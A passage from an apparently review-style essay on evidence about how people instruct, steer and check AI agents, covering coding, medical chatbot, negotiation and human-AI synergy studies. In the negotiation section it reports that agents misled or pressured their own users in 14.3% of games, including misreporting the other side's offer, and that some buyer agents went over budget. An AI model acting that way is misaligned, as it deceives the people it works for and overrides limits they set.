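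A clear request can also look expert even if its writer is not. Of the two programmers with the crashing function, the one who specifies a return value of zero would probably get the higher rating, though both may know the code equally well. The rating therefore comes close to measuring how well someone delegated in one session. It is much weaker evidence of collaborative ability, which would have to carry over across tasks.

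Nobody assigned the tasks at random, either, so Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month, estimated value and broad type of occupation. Experts' prompts led to about 12 actions each and novices' to about five, a difference of 140%. That difference fell to about 41%, or 9% for each of the four steps up the expertise scale, after Anthropic controlled for the type and value of the work, the month, the occupation and the model. The success rates in the table are already adjusted, but some differences in difficulty surely remain. The estimated value of a task is a model's guess at what a freelancer would charge, and two jobs with the same price can differ in how easily a user can describe them.

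Another weakness is that whether a session counts as troubled depends partly on whether the user notices that something is wrong, because the signs of trouble include frustration and repeated attempts. A session in which a novice accepts a broken script without comment may not be counted. The gap between 4% and 15% is consistent with experts being better at recovering from mistakes, but the two groups may have faced different problems.

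Anthropic sells the product it studied, and outsiders cannot check the ratings because the sessions are private. The small gap between occupations helps the company sell a coding tool to people who can't program, while the poor results for novices do not. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that knowing the task helps people direct an agent, but it does not establish that teaching a novice the subject would double their success rate.

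### When agents hide differences in skill

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), a randomised experiment, seems at first to suggest the opposite. In it, 54 computer science students built a browser game, a variant of noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Half used an agent that edited their files directly, and the other half used a chatbot that could not see their code and offered only syntax help and generic snippets of up to five lines. All the students had first taken a 12-question quiz on the web languages involved.

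The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements. Students with better quiz results built better games in the chatbot group but not in the agent group, because nearly every game built with the agent scored highly. An employer or teacher who looked only at those games could not have told the stronger programmers from the weaker ones.

The difference reappeared when the researchers asked each student 12 questions about the code they had just submitted. In both groups, students with more background knowledge understood their code better, and the agent group understood its code much less well than the chatbot group. All the students then added features with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. But among students whose first games were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. This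 last comparison is less reliable than the others because the agent affected how good the first game was.

Students who reviewed the agent's work more carefully also understood it better. The seven who accepted changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, while the six who let changes through by sending the next prompt answered 62%. The careful reviewers had also done better on the first quiz, so their habits may not have caused the difference. Only 27 students used the agent, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of background skill on the game too. The agent ran on GPT-4.1, a model from 2025.

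The difference in what people had to supply helps reconcile the experiment with the Claude Code study. Balepur and colleagues gave every student a full list of requirements, so the students hardly needed to decide what to build, and 25 of the 27 agent users copied parts of the list straight into their prompts. The students could also play the game to see whether it worked, and many faults were visible on the screen. Claude Code users had to make most of the planning decisions themselves. The two studies also measured different skills. The students' quiz tested knowledge of programming. Having a programming occupation made little difference in the Claude Code data either, but knowledge of the task did matter.

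Working with an agent probably hides differences in people's skill when someone else has written a complete specification, the agent usually succeeds, and anyone can see when it fails. Most coding benchmarks provide a complete specification by design. Differences are likely to show when the person must work out what they want, when a wrong result looks plausible, or when the agent gets stuck and needs a useful correction. They are also likely to show later, when someone has to explain or change the work without the agent.

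### What people got from medical chatbots

Someone asking for medical advice may not know which facts matter, and usually cannot test the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues measured how much this affects the result in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They recruited 1,298 people in the UK and gave each up to two of ten written scenarios, such as a student who develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose among five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

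The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or a trusted health website. The trial was an uplift study, which compares what people achieve with and without access to an AI model. Researchers also use this design to study what novices can do in biology.

When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and the control group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group. The gap between the models alone and the people using them is much smaller on this measure, and for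 Llama 3 it could be due to chance.

Bean and colleagues also checked whether a relevant condition came up at any point in each conversation, so readers can see where the first gap arose.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model, in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
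| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The rate at which a relevant condition was named fell by an average of about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. So the larger drop came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. The scoring may exaggerate the overall gap, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list. This favours long answers, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average.

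The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the participant added symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came. People may be aware of this risk without knowing how to avoid it. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), a small interview study, six of 15 people worried about leaving something important out of their first message. Four of the five participants over 65 worked from earlier clinical notes to avoid leaving things out.

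Two participants in the Oxford trial gave GPT-4o similar descriptions of a brain bleed, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, so the messages differed in information as well as wording, though Bean and colleagues present the case as inconsistent responses to similar messages. A doctor would have asked the first participant how the headache began, and the other symptoms were alarming enough without that detail.

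Participants struggled to choose among the models' suggestions, and were only slightly better than the models at picking out relevant conditions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions in participants' final answers. Some participants had narrowed the conversation themselves by asking questions such as whether stress could be the cause. One explained a choice by saying that the AI "seemed pretty confident". In two conversations, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details.

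Some participants guided the model well. When Llama 3 misread the symptoms of a kidney stone, one user redirected it and reached the right conclusion. Another withheld a fact so they could later test the model's suggestions against it. That person delegated badly by the usual standard, which is whether the request is complete, but the withheld fact gave them a way to check the answer.

### Simulated patients did better than real ones

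Bean and colleagues then repeated the trial without people. GPT-4o played the patient, instructed to use lay language and not invent symptoms, and consulted each of the three models ten times per scenario. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, well above the rates for human participants.

Simulated patients and real people also failed in different scenarios. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did, whereas real people varied much more. Across scenarios, a ten-point rise in simulated patients' accuracy was associated with a rise of only two to three points in people's accuracy at choosing what to do, and with no improvement in naming conditions. Ten scenarios per model are too few to rule out a modest relationship, but the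 results rule out a close match.

A simulated patient has the whole scenario in its instructions and can pass on any part of it without forgetting or getting bored. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* had the same advantage. Both simulations can show whether a model can ask useful questions, but they are poor substitutes for people for estimating how often real users will succeed. A benchmark of medical exam questions was no better at predicting this. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

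The human conversations date from August to October 2024, so the trial does not show how people would fare with current models. A newer model might ask about the onset of a headache unprompted, or state its main conclusion more clearly. Bean and colleagues were unsure whether better models would close the gap or only raise the score of the model alone.

A larger trial has since tested part of the explanation. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomised 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app to describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one version the user led the conversation, as in an ordinary chatbot. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and each was significantly more accurate than the first, by about 28% on average. The researchers counted a list of five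 diagnoses as accurate if it included the one the participant reported receiving from a clinician.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can recover information that users would otherwise leave out. But Breda and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, scored the chatbot's list rather than the conclusions participants drew from it, so the study does not replicate the Oxford trial. They attribute the Oxford result largely to users giving incomplete information, but the larger loss in that trial came afterwards, when people had to decide which suggestion to believe.

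### Questions can make people check less

Questions from the chatbot may even make that later step worse. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, asked 180 people to use an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as renting a flat or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received one correct recommendation and two that each broke a stated requirement. In the smart lock scenario, the assistant could ask whether the user wanted to install the lock or have someone else do it. A faulty recommendation could match that preference but break the requirement to have the lock installed within a week.

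People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the recommendations, wrote fewer follow-up requests and accepted more recommendations unchanged, including faulty ones. They were more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the questions had covered than in a part they had not. Most participants had said beforehand that they always or often checked details themselves when working with AI.

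The recommendations that followed questions also reflected the participants' answers, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being asked from that of receiving a more personal reply. The decisions were hypothetical, and the errors were far more frequent than most users would expect. Still, the result complicates the case for clarifying questions. In the model at the start of this section, questions raise a, the chance that an attempt is right, but may lower n, the chance that the person notices when it is wrong. If a rose from 50% to 70% while n fell from 90% to 50%, a persistent user's success rate would drop from 84% to 81%.

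In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 licensed physicians each worked through 16 cases with a language model, without being told that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The model's help made them more accurate overall, but despite their training, they also relied on some of its errors.

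## Instructions to agents that then act alone

When an agent negotiates for someone, that person may learn the result only after the deal is final. The chance of a correction in the previous section's formula is then zero, so success depends only on a, the chance that the agent's first attempt is right. Negotiation is therefore a good way to study written instructions on their own. Researchers can score each outcome by its price, and because the agents need no further human input, they can run the same instructions many times, against different opponents or on a different model.

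Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, measured how the principal's absence affects an agent's earnings in 11,200 negotiations across seven games and eight models. In one condition, the agent received a description of its principal's preferences and then acted alone. In another, it had to learn the preferences from a simulated user, whom it could consult before and during the bargaining and who had to approve the deal. Agents with a user earned 13.7% more on average than those acting alone. The gain was 7.0% when the user took part only in the opening consultation, and it disappeared when the user gave only replies such as "I'll leave it to you".

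The agents acting alone had the preferences in their prompts, so missing information does not explain why they did worse. The user, played by GPT-5.6 Terra, may have encouraged the agents to bargain harder, since agents with a user made more aggressive opening offers on average. A principal might be able to put some of that encouragement into the written instructions. Having an active user also caused problems, as the agent misled or pressured its own user in 14.3% of games, for example by misreporting the other side's offer.

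### One car, many playbooks

In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra tested how much it matters who writes the instructions. They asked people to write a "strategic playbook" for agents negotiating over a 2020 Toyota Camry, with one prompt for the buyer's agent and one for the seller's. The seller could otherwise trade the car in for $18,000, and the buyer could buy one from a dealer for $22,000, so a deal gave them $4,000 to divide. At $20,500, the seller would gain $2,500 and the buyer $1,500. If the agents failed to agree, neither side gained anything.

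Each participant's bonus was their average gain in the two roles divided by 1,000, so everyone had the same goal, and an even split in both roles would pay $2. Participants saw examples of good and bad prompts and could simulate negotiations as often as they liked before submitting their own prompts. Other participants bargained over the same car themselves, in real time.

Deals between agents varied at least as much as deals between people, which suggests that the agents did not smooth out human differences. eLLMo's summary of the experiment, *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets*, reports that 299 people wrote prompts and 304 bargained themselves, and that the variance was 16.5% higher among the agents. About 35% of the deals between people split the gain evenly, compared with about 14% of those between agents. eLLMo has an interest in this result because it sells simulated shoppers,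 a product that depends on instructions making a difference.

In their slides, Imas and colleagues report that the participants' personal characteristics explained about 16.9% of the variation in outcomes, while embeddings of the prompts explained about 63%. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The two percentages overlap, so they shouldn't be added. The agents had no information about who wrote their instructions, so a participant's personality or gender could affect the outcome only through the prompt. The difference between the percentages suggests that these characteristics are a poor guide to who will write a good prompt.

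The 63% may be too high. An embedding can contain hundreds of numbers or more, so a statistical model can fit chance differences among a few hundred prompts unless researchers test it on prompts it has not seen. The slides give the percentage but not the method. eLLMo attributes about 73% of the variation to who wrote the buyer and seller prompts. The two figures are compatible, because when each person wrote one prompt per role, the text of a prompt can't explain more of the variation than the identity of its author.

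The experiment's design also made a large percentage likely. Everyone had the same car, goal and model, so little except the prompts and the model's randomness could cause variation. In the coding trial described in the first section, the tasks differed greatly from one another, so its percentages are not comparable with these. The Camry experiment is good evidence that differences between prompts caused more variation than chance did, but it can't establish how they would compare with differences between cars or models.

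### Machine fluency and specification hazard

Imas and colleagues use "machine fluency" to mean the ability to instruct an AI agent so that it pursues one's own objective. This is narrower than delegation quality because it excludes steering and checking the agent. It also differs from bargaining skill. According to eLLMo, women did worse than men as sellers when people did their own bargaining, but seller agents instructed by women did better than those instructed by men. One negotiation over a car can't establish that machine fluency is a stable skill, because someone who writes a good playbook for that negotiation might instruct an agent poorly on another task.

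"Specification hazard" is the risk that an agent pursues something other than its principal's objective because the instructions are incomplete and the principal can't see how the agent will fill the gaps. Imas and colleagues argue that outcomes with AI agents will depend less on incentives, such as pay tied to results, and more on how closely the agent's aims match the principal's (alignment).

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), for example, buyer agents received a budget and an instruction to get the lowest possible price. Even with the same instruction, they compromised more readily when the budget was high. The budget was meant as a limit, but the agents may have taken it as a sign of what the buyer was willing to pay. A principal who states a generous maximum may therefore pay more than one who withholds it, which few people would expect when writing the request. Some agents also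 went over budget.

### Anthropic's office market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) seems to suggest that instructions matter much less. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agents should negotiate. Anthropic used the answers to write a prompt for each person's agent and gave each agent $100 to spend. The agents then advertised and haggled on Slack, the company's messaging system, without consulting anyone.

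Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's leading model at the time. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. One of the all-Opus markets was real, meaning the employees exchanged the goods their agents traded, and it produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

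The table compares the effect of having the stronger model with the effect of asking for aggressive bargaining. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| Outcome | Opus rather than Haiku | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an item sold | +6.6 points (p = 0.057) | +5.2 points (p = 0.43) |
| Price received by seller | +$2.68 (p = 0.030) | +$0.95 after accounting for asking prices (p = 0.275) |
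| Price paid by buyer | −$2.45 (p = 0.015) | +$0.56 (p = 0.778) |

The average item sold for about $20, so the advantage of having Opus was substantial. One Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Other research also finds that stronger models bargain better. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes a study in which weaker seller agents made up to 14% less profit than in negotiations between equally capable agents. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which kept the prompts fixed, found that more capable models realised more of the value available in supply contracts.

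The evidence that aggressive instructions made no difference is weaker. Anthropic could compare the same people and items under both models because it assigned the models at random in two of the markets. To measure the effect of instructions, it had to compare different people selling different belongings. It also did not assign the bargaining styles at random. Claude read the interviews afterwards and judged which participants had asked for aggression.

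These estimates are therefore imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of aggressive instructions, calculated from the p-value, runs from buyers paying about $3.30 less to paying about $4.50 more. The instructions could thus have saved buyers more than Opus did, or cost them money. The estimated effects of the model and the instructions on the chance of a sale are similar, and neither is statistically significant.

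Sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining received about $6 more for each item they sold. Their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average, which accounts for most of the difference. But the sellers chose those prices as part of their instructions, just as they chose the tone. Controlling for asking price shows whether an aggressive manner helps at a given price, but it leaves out one of the main ways a tough negotiator might earn more. Still, people with more valuable belongings would ask for more and receive more, so the comparison can't establish how much asking for more raised the sale price.

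The agents followed instructions about style. One bargained throughout as an unlucky cowboy because the employee it represented had asked it to. Missing facts caused more obvious trouble, as when another employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned.

Principals also had difficulty telling how well their agents had done. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku, a split that could easily be due to chance. Fairness ratings averaged 4.05 for deals by Opus agents and 4.06 for deals by Haiku agents, on a seven-point scale where four meant fair to both sides. Someone who sees only the final price of a bike can't tell what a better agent, or a better instruction, would have got for it.

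### What won the MIT competition

A tournament at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did show an effect of style. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025), published in *PNAS* in 2026, describes how 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents, then tested and revised them over several rounds. In the final, each agent faced every other agent twice in each of three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The whole competition consisted of 180,098 negotiations.

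GPT-4.5 rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth and dominance. Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. In the rental and job negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points and dominant agents earned more. A hypothetical warm agent that closed 90% of its negotiations and took 48% of the available gain in each deal would average 43% across all its negotiations. A ruthless one that closed 70% and took 55% would average less than 39%.

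MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes some of the prompts. "The Art of the Deal" contained instructions to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness, and other agents often walked away from the agent using it. "Therapist 2.0" contained instructions to build rapport above all, then use what the agent learned to get as much value as possible. Its agent did well at reaching deals and claiming value. Another agent claimed a lot of value by tricking its opponents into revealing their private limits, but their strong dissatisfaction lowered its overall ranking.

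The overall winner, "NegoMate", had its agent prepare before each negotiation by working out its role, how much each issue mattered, what the other side might want and when to walk away. The agent hid this analysis from its opponents. The prompt described a way of working, as did the instruction that improved GPT-5's office documents. Models that reason at length before answering may now do much of this preparation without being told to.

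The researchers didn't randomly assign warmth in this study either. People who wrote warm prompts may also have been better negotiators or given clearer instructions, and the main analysis accounted only for warmth and dominance. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if the other is cold.

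### Why the results differ

The three experiments gave principals different amounts of work to do and examined different features of their instructions.

| | Agentic Interactions | Project Deal | MIT competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompt | Written by the participant | Based on an interview by Claude | Written by the participant |
| Practice | Unlimited simulations | None | Test rounds with feedback |
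| Reward | Bonus tied to gains | The goods, plus unspent money | Prizes for the best agents |
| What the agents traded | One standard car | More than 500 listed items | A chair, a rental and a job |
| What the researchers examined | The whole prompt | Whether it was aggressive | Warmth and dominance |

The interview probably explains part of the difference. Claude asked the employees about items, prices and negotiating style, so someone who would not have thought to state a minimum price could still give one. The people who wrote the Camry playbooks had to decide for themselves what their agents needed to know. Such an interview makes prompts more alike, so differences in writing skill matter less.

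A product can go further and supply the whole strategy. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three, with different kinds of AI help in each game. They earned the most on average when they could let an agent act for them, although they preferred an advisor that only recommended moves. The researchers had written the agent's prompt, so the participants' main decision was when to delegate.

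Anthropic also examined only one feature of the instructions, whether the principal wanted aggression. A playbook can set an opening offer, a walk-away price, the size of each concession and what to do when the other side refuses to move. The embeddings can reflect all of these, but a label for aggression misses most of them. The label could explain almost nothing even if the instructions as a whole explained a great deal. So the null result in Project Deal doesn't contradict the 63%, although Anthropic notes some tension between the findings.

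The participants' goals differed too. One employee wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler", since the other traders were colleagues. If that employee's agent was pleasant and sold a lamp at a low price, it did what the employee wanted, so the price is no sign of poor delegation. In the Camry experiment, the bonus made the negotiated gain the right measure for everyone. Anthropic's employees also probably vary less than the general public in their ability to instruct Claude, which would make any effect of that ability harder to detect.

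Aggression may also have had less effect in an office market because a seller whose agent drives away one buyer can try another, and a buyer facing an unreasonable price can look for something else. In the Camry and MIT negotiations, each agent had one opponent at a time and a failed negotiation ended there.

The findings about models may also be compatible. Imas and colleagues report that better models made little difference, whereas Opus had a clear advantage in Project Deal. But that advantage came from having a better model than someone else. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when both used Opus, though the items in the two groups differed. If Imas and colleagues gave both sides the better model, the improvements would largely have cancelled out.

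### An experiment that would decide

To separate these explanations, researchers could vary the source of the prompt, its content and the model independently. The gain from one negotiation against a fixed panel of opponents would then be

Y = μ + α(model) + π(principal) + γ(model, principal) + ε

This is the first section's equation with the principal in place of the harness. α is again the effect of the model, π is the effect of the person who gives the instructions, and γ is how much that person's effect depends on the model. In an experiment using this equation, all participants would trade the same goods. The researchers would set each participant's private values for the goods, and each participant would receive a bonus tied to their own gains. Half the participants, chosen at random, would write their own prompts. The others would answer a standard interview, and a language model would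 turn their answers into prompts. Each prompt would run many times on a weak model and a strong one.

If the interview explains Anthropic's result, π should vary much less among people who were interviewed than among those who weren't. If π varies about equally in both groups, something else must explain the result, perhaps something about the participants. Researchers could test that by recruiting both AI company employees and members of the public. Because α and the spread of π would be in the same units, they could also compare directly whether a better model helps more than better instructions.

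An experiment could separate the effect of style from that of goals and limits by changing only the tone in some versions of each prompt, and only the opening offer and walk-away price in others. If the MIT result reflects a real effect of style, a warmer tone should produce more deals even when those prices stay the same. Running the same prompts in a market with many alternative buyers would show whether this advantage depends on having a single opponent.

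Anthropic could run part of this test without recruiting anyone, by rerunning its market with the prompts from the original interviews. A random half of the prompts would include an added instruction to bargain aggressively, and a second run would switch the halves. The same snowboard would then go on sale with and without the instruction, at the same asking price, which would make the comparison about as precise as the one between Opus and Haiku.

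## Measuring a person's skill at working with AI

The Camry experiment could compare principals fairly because everyone traded the same car. People usually take on different tasks, so a high success rate may come from a skilled principal or from easy work. Exam designers face the same problem when candidates answer different questions. Their standard solution is item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of questions at the same time. Riedl and Weidmann (2026) used it in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* to estimate how well people solve problems alone and how well they do so with an AI model.

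### Ability minus difficulty

Item response theory puts ability and difficulty on the same scale, measured in log-odds. The odds of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, a 73% chance has log-odds of 1, and a 27% chance has log-odds of −1. In the simplest version of the theory,

log-odds of a correct answer = ability − difficulty

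which is the same as

Pr(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Someone with an ability of 1 therefore has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 27% chance at difficulty 2. Suppose Ana and Ben each answer two of three questions correctly, but most people who tried Ben's questions got them wrong. Ben's estimated ability is then higher than Ana's. The method needs many people to answer each question, since their answers show how difficult it is.

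A given difference in ability changes the chance of success most when that chance is near 50%. One extra unit of ability raises a 50% chance to 73%, but a 95% chance only to 98%.

### Two abilities from twelve questions

The data come from Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, who recruited people online to answer multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, for a bonus of ten cents per correct answer. The chatbot was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, assigned at random. Riedl and Weidmann analysed answers from 667 people to 396 questions, and gave each person two abilities:

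Alone: log-odds = θ − β

With AI: log-odds = κ − (β + γ)

Here θ is the person's ability when working alone, and κ is their ability when working with AI. β is the question's difficulty for people working alone, and γ is how much that difficulty changes when people have the chatbot. This model predicted held-out answers clearly better than a model with a single ability per person.

People answered 55.5% of the questions correctly on their own. After adjusting for difficulty and ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that Llama raised this by 16 percentage points and GPT-4o by 24. On their own, Llama scored 39% and GPT-4o 71%, a gap of 32 points, but the results of the people using them differed by only about six points.

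Working with AI also made people's abilities more alike. Riedl and Weidmann report that the variance in ability fell by 59%, from 1.39 to 0.58. The standard deviation, which is in the same units as ability, fell by about 35%. People with low solo ability gained the most, partly because the best had little room to improve on these questions. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports a similar pattern from a randomised experiment in which 1,174 adults solved a business problem. AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated participants but did not close it, because the more educated used the assistant somewhat more effectively.

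The correlation between solo ability and ability with AI was 0.34, so people who did better alone tended to do better with AI, but with many exceptions. These findings describe the group and can't be used to rank its members, because three questions are too few to tell most participants apart. In one version of the model, the typical uncertainty about a person's solo ability was 0.91 units, more than the standard deviation of 0.85 between people.

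### How much a good collaborator gains

In a further model, Riedl and Weidmann separated the part of collaborative ability that solo ability does not predict. For a question of average difficulty, the result is roughly

log-odds with AI = baseline + 0.46 × θ + 0.65 × separate collaborative skill

When someone works alone, one unit of solo ability adds 1.00 to the log-odds of a correct answer, which raises a 50% chance to 73%. With AI, the same unit adds only 0.46, which raises a 50% chance to 61%. Working with AI therefore removes about half the advantage of being good at the questions.

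One standard deviation of separate collaborative skill adds 0.65 to the log-odds of success. If an average collaborator has a 50% chance of success, someone one standard deviation below average has a 34% chance and someone one standard deviation above has a 66% chance. This 32-point gap could plausibly be as small as 21 points or as large as 39. If the average collaborator instead has a 75% chance, which is closer to what people achieved with these chatbots, the other two have chances of 61% and 85%. That 24-point gap is still much larger than the six-point gap between people using GPT-4o and people using Llama.

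The figures 0.46 and 0.65 use different units, so they do not show that collaborative skill matters more than solo ability. The paper's appendix fixes the standard deviation of separate collaborative skill at 1, while solo ability remains in log-odds. Other versions of the model put the standard deviation of solo ability at 0.85 or 1.18. At those values, one standard deviation of solo ability would add 0.39 to 0.54 log-odds with AI, enough to raise a 50% chance to 60–63%. Given the uncertainty, the two abilities matter about equally.

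Collaborative skill helped more on questions that the model tended to answer correctly by itself. With GPT-4o, the log-odds advantage of someone one standard deviation above average in this skill grew by about 0.5 when a question was one standard deviation easier for the model. Riedl and Weidmann infer that stronger models will make collaborative skill more valuable. That is a considerable extrapolation, because giving GPT-4o an easier question is not the same as using a better model. Adding interactions between skill and question difficulty also improved the statistical model's predictions by little more than the margin of error. And if a better AI model brings nearly everyone close to 100% accuracy, even a large log-odds advantage will amount to only a few percentage points.

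### How distinct the skill is

Riedl and Weidmann give very different figures for the share of variation in collaborative ability that is separate from solo ability. That share is 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the two abilities, so it depends heavily on which correlation they use.

| Abilities compared | Correlation | Share of variance not in common |
|---|---|---|
| Solo and with AI, main estimate | 0.34 | 88% |
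| Solo and with AI, people with six solo answers | 0.64 | 59% |
| The same, upper end of the 95% interval | 0.79 | 38% |
| Solo ability measured twice | 0.82 | 33% |

The last row checks the method by correlating two measurements of the same solo ability. These should correlate perfectly once the model has allowed for chance, but the estimate was 0.82, with an interval from 0.61 to 0.98. The correlation of 0.64 between solo and joint work is therefore less striking, since two rounds of solo work might correlate almost as weakly. However, among people with six solo answers, the model with two abilities predicted answers better than the model with one.

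The participants who gave more than three solo answers may also be unusual, because all of them had to answer each question themselves before they could consult the chatbot. Answering first may make their final answers depend more on solo ability, in which case 0.64 would be too high for people who go straight to the chatbot. The evidence supports a separate skill, but 88% is probably too high, and it is unclear from the data whether the true share is nearer a third or two thirds.

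### Whether the pair outperforms the model

The 32-point gap between the two models comes from a test in which each had to answer with a single letter and no working. People who used the same models received ordinary replies with explanations. When Chang and colleagues let the models answer freely, the gap was 25 points. The gap between users of one model and users of the other was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbots and 5 points among those who had answered first.

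The choice of test matters more for the claim that people and AI achieve something together that neither could alone. Riedl and Weidmann report that people using GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o by itself. But Chang and colleagues found that when GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it did significantly better alone than with people on the maths questions.

The same problem affects the argument that participants did more than copy. Riedl and Weidmann found that people improved even on questions the AI "could not solve", meaning it got them wrong at least half the time when limited to a one-letter answer. GPT-4o might well solve such a question in a conversation, and the participant could then copy the correct answer. For comparison, Riedl and Weidmann analysed an older experiment in which people saw an AI's advice but could not reply to it. When the advice was wrong, people did worse on all 23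 questions than those working alone. Riedl and Weidmann see this as evidence that conversation adds something. However, the older experiment recorded the advice people actually saw, so the difference may partly reflect how each dataset defines a question the AI got wrong.

A better test used each model's free answers, 50 per question. On questions that both the person and the model would probably get wrong, the pair did 4.6 points better than if they had always relied on whichever was more likely to be right. This is some evidence of a small joint gain. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automatically updated meta-analysis, finds that across many other experiments, people and AI together do about a third of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two alone.

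People may differ in how much of the model's ability they waste, not only in how much they add to it. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that in 8.6% of cases, someone who would have been right alone was wrong with GPT-4o. About two thirds of these cases involved questions that GPT-4o usually got right. Participants in the Oxford medical trial similarly failed to use correct suggestions.

### Judging what the AI knows

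Riedl and Weidmann suggest that collaborative skill depends partly on theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else knows, believes and intends. With an AI model, this means judging what information it has, what it still needs and where it may go wrong. For example, a programmer who realises that the agent has no information about the monthly sales report has a reason to mention that the function should return zero.

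GPT-4.1 rated each participant's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind, such as filling a gap in the AI's knowledge, asking it to confirm an answer or pointing out a possible mistake. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but the ratings had no clear link to how well they did alone. The ratings' correlation with separate collaborative skill was 0.22, so theory of mind as measured here accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that skill. People also received better replies on questions where their messages showed more of these signs than usual. A stable characteristic, such as long experience with chatbots, can't explain this difference between questions.

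None of this shows that people got better results because they thought about what the AI knew. The ratings were based on the same messages that produced the replies, so a clear and complete message could raise both the rating and the quality of the reply. The rating instructions listed "answer this question", sent without the question, as a sign of poor theory of mind, though it is simply an underspecified request. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for the messages' length, their spelling and how far they departed from the original question, but these only roughly indicate whether a message contained what the model needed.

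Better replies could also have caused the higher ratings. The ratings covered whole conversations, including what people wrote after a reply, and a helpful reply may encourage someone to thank the chatbot or ask a thoughtful follow-up. A narrower rating that excluded politeness gave a stronger result, which is evidence against thanks as the explanation, but not against follow-up questions. GPT-4.1 also judged the quality of the replies, so any bias in its judgement could affect both measures. A causal test would randomly assign some people to consider what the model knows before they write.

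One control variable, how much people rewrote the original question, was more strongly associated with reply quality than theory of mind was. The more people rewrote the question, the worse the reply they received. An exam question already specifies the task completely, so rewriting it mostly risks losing information.

### What an exam question leaves out

ChatBench participants had little to delegate. They had to send the chatbot at least one message for each question, so they could not choose whether to use it. They didn't need to work out what they wanted, and they could pick the final answer from a short list. They only had to steer a short conversation and decide whether to believe the result. A person directing an agent that changes dozens of files over an hour must also set limits, supply context and check work that may look finished when it isn't.

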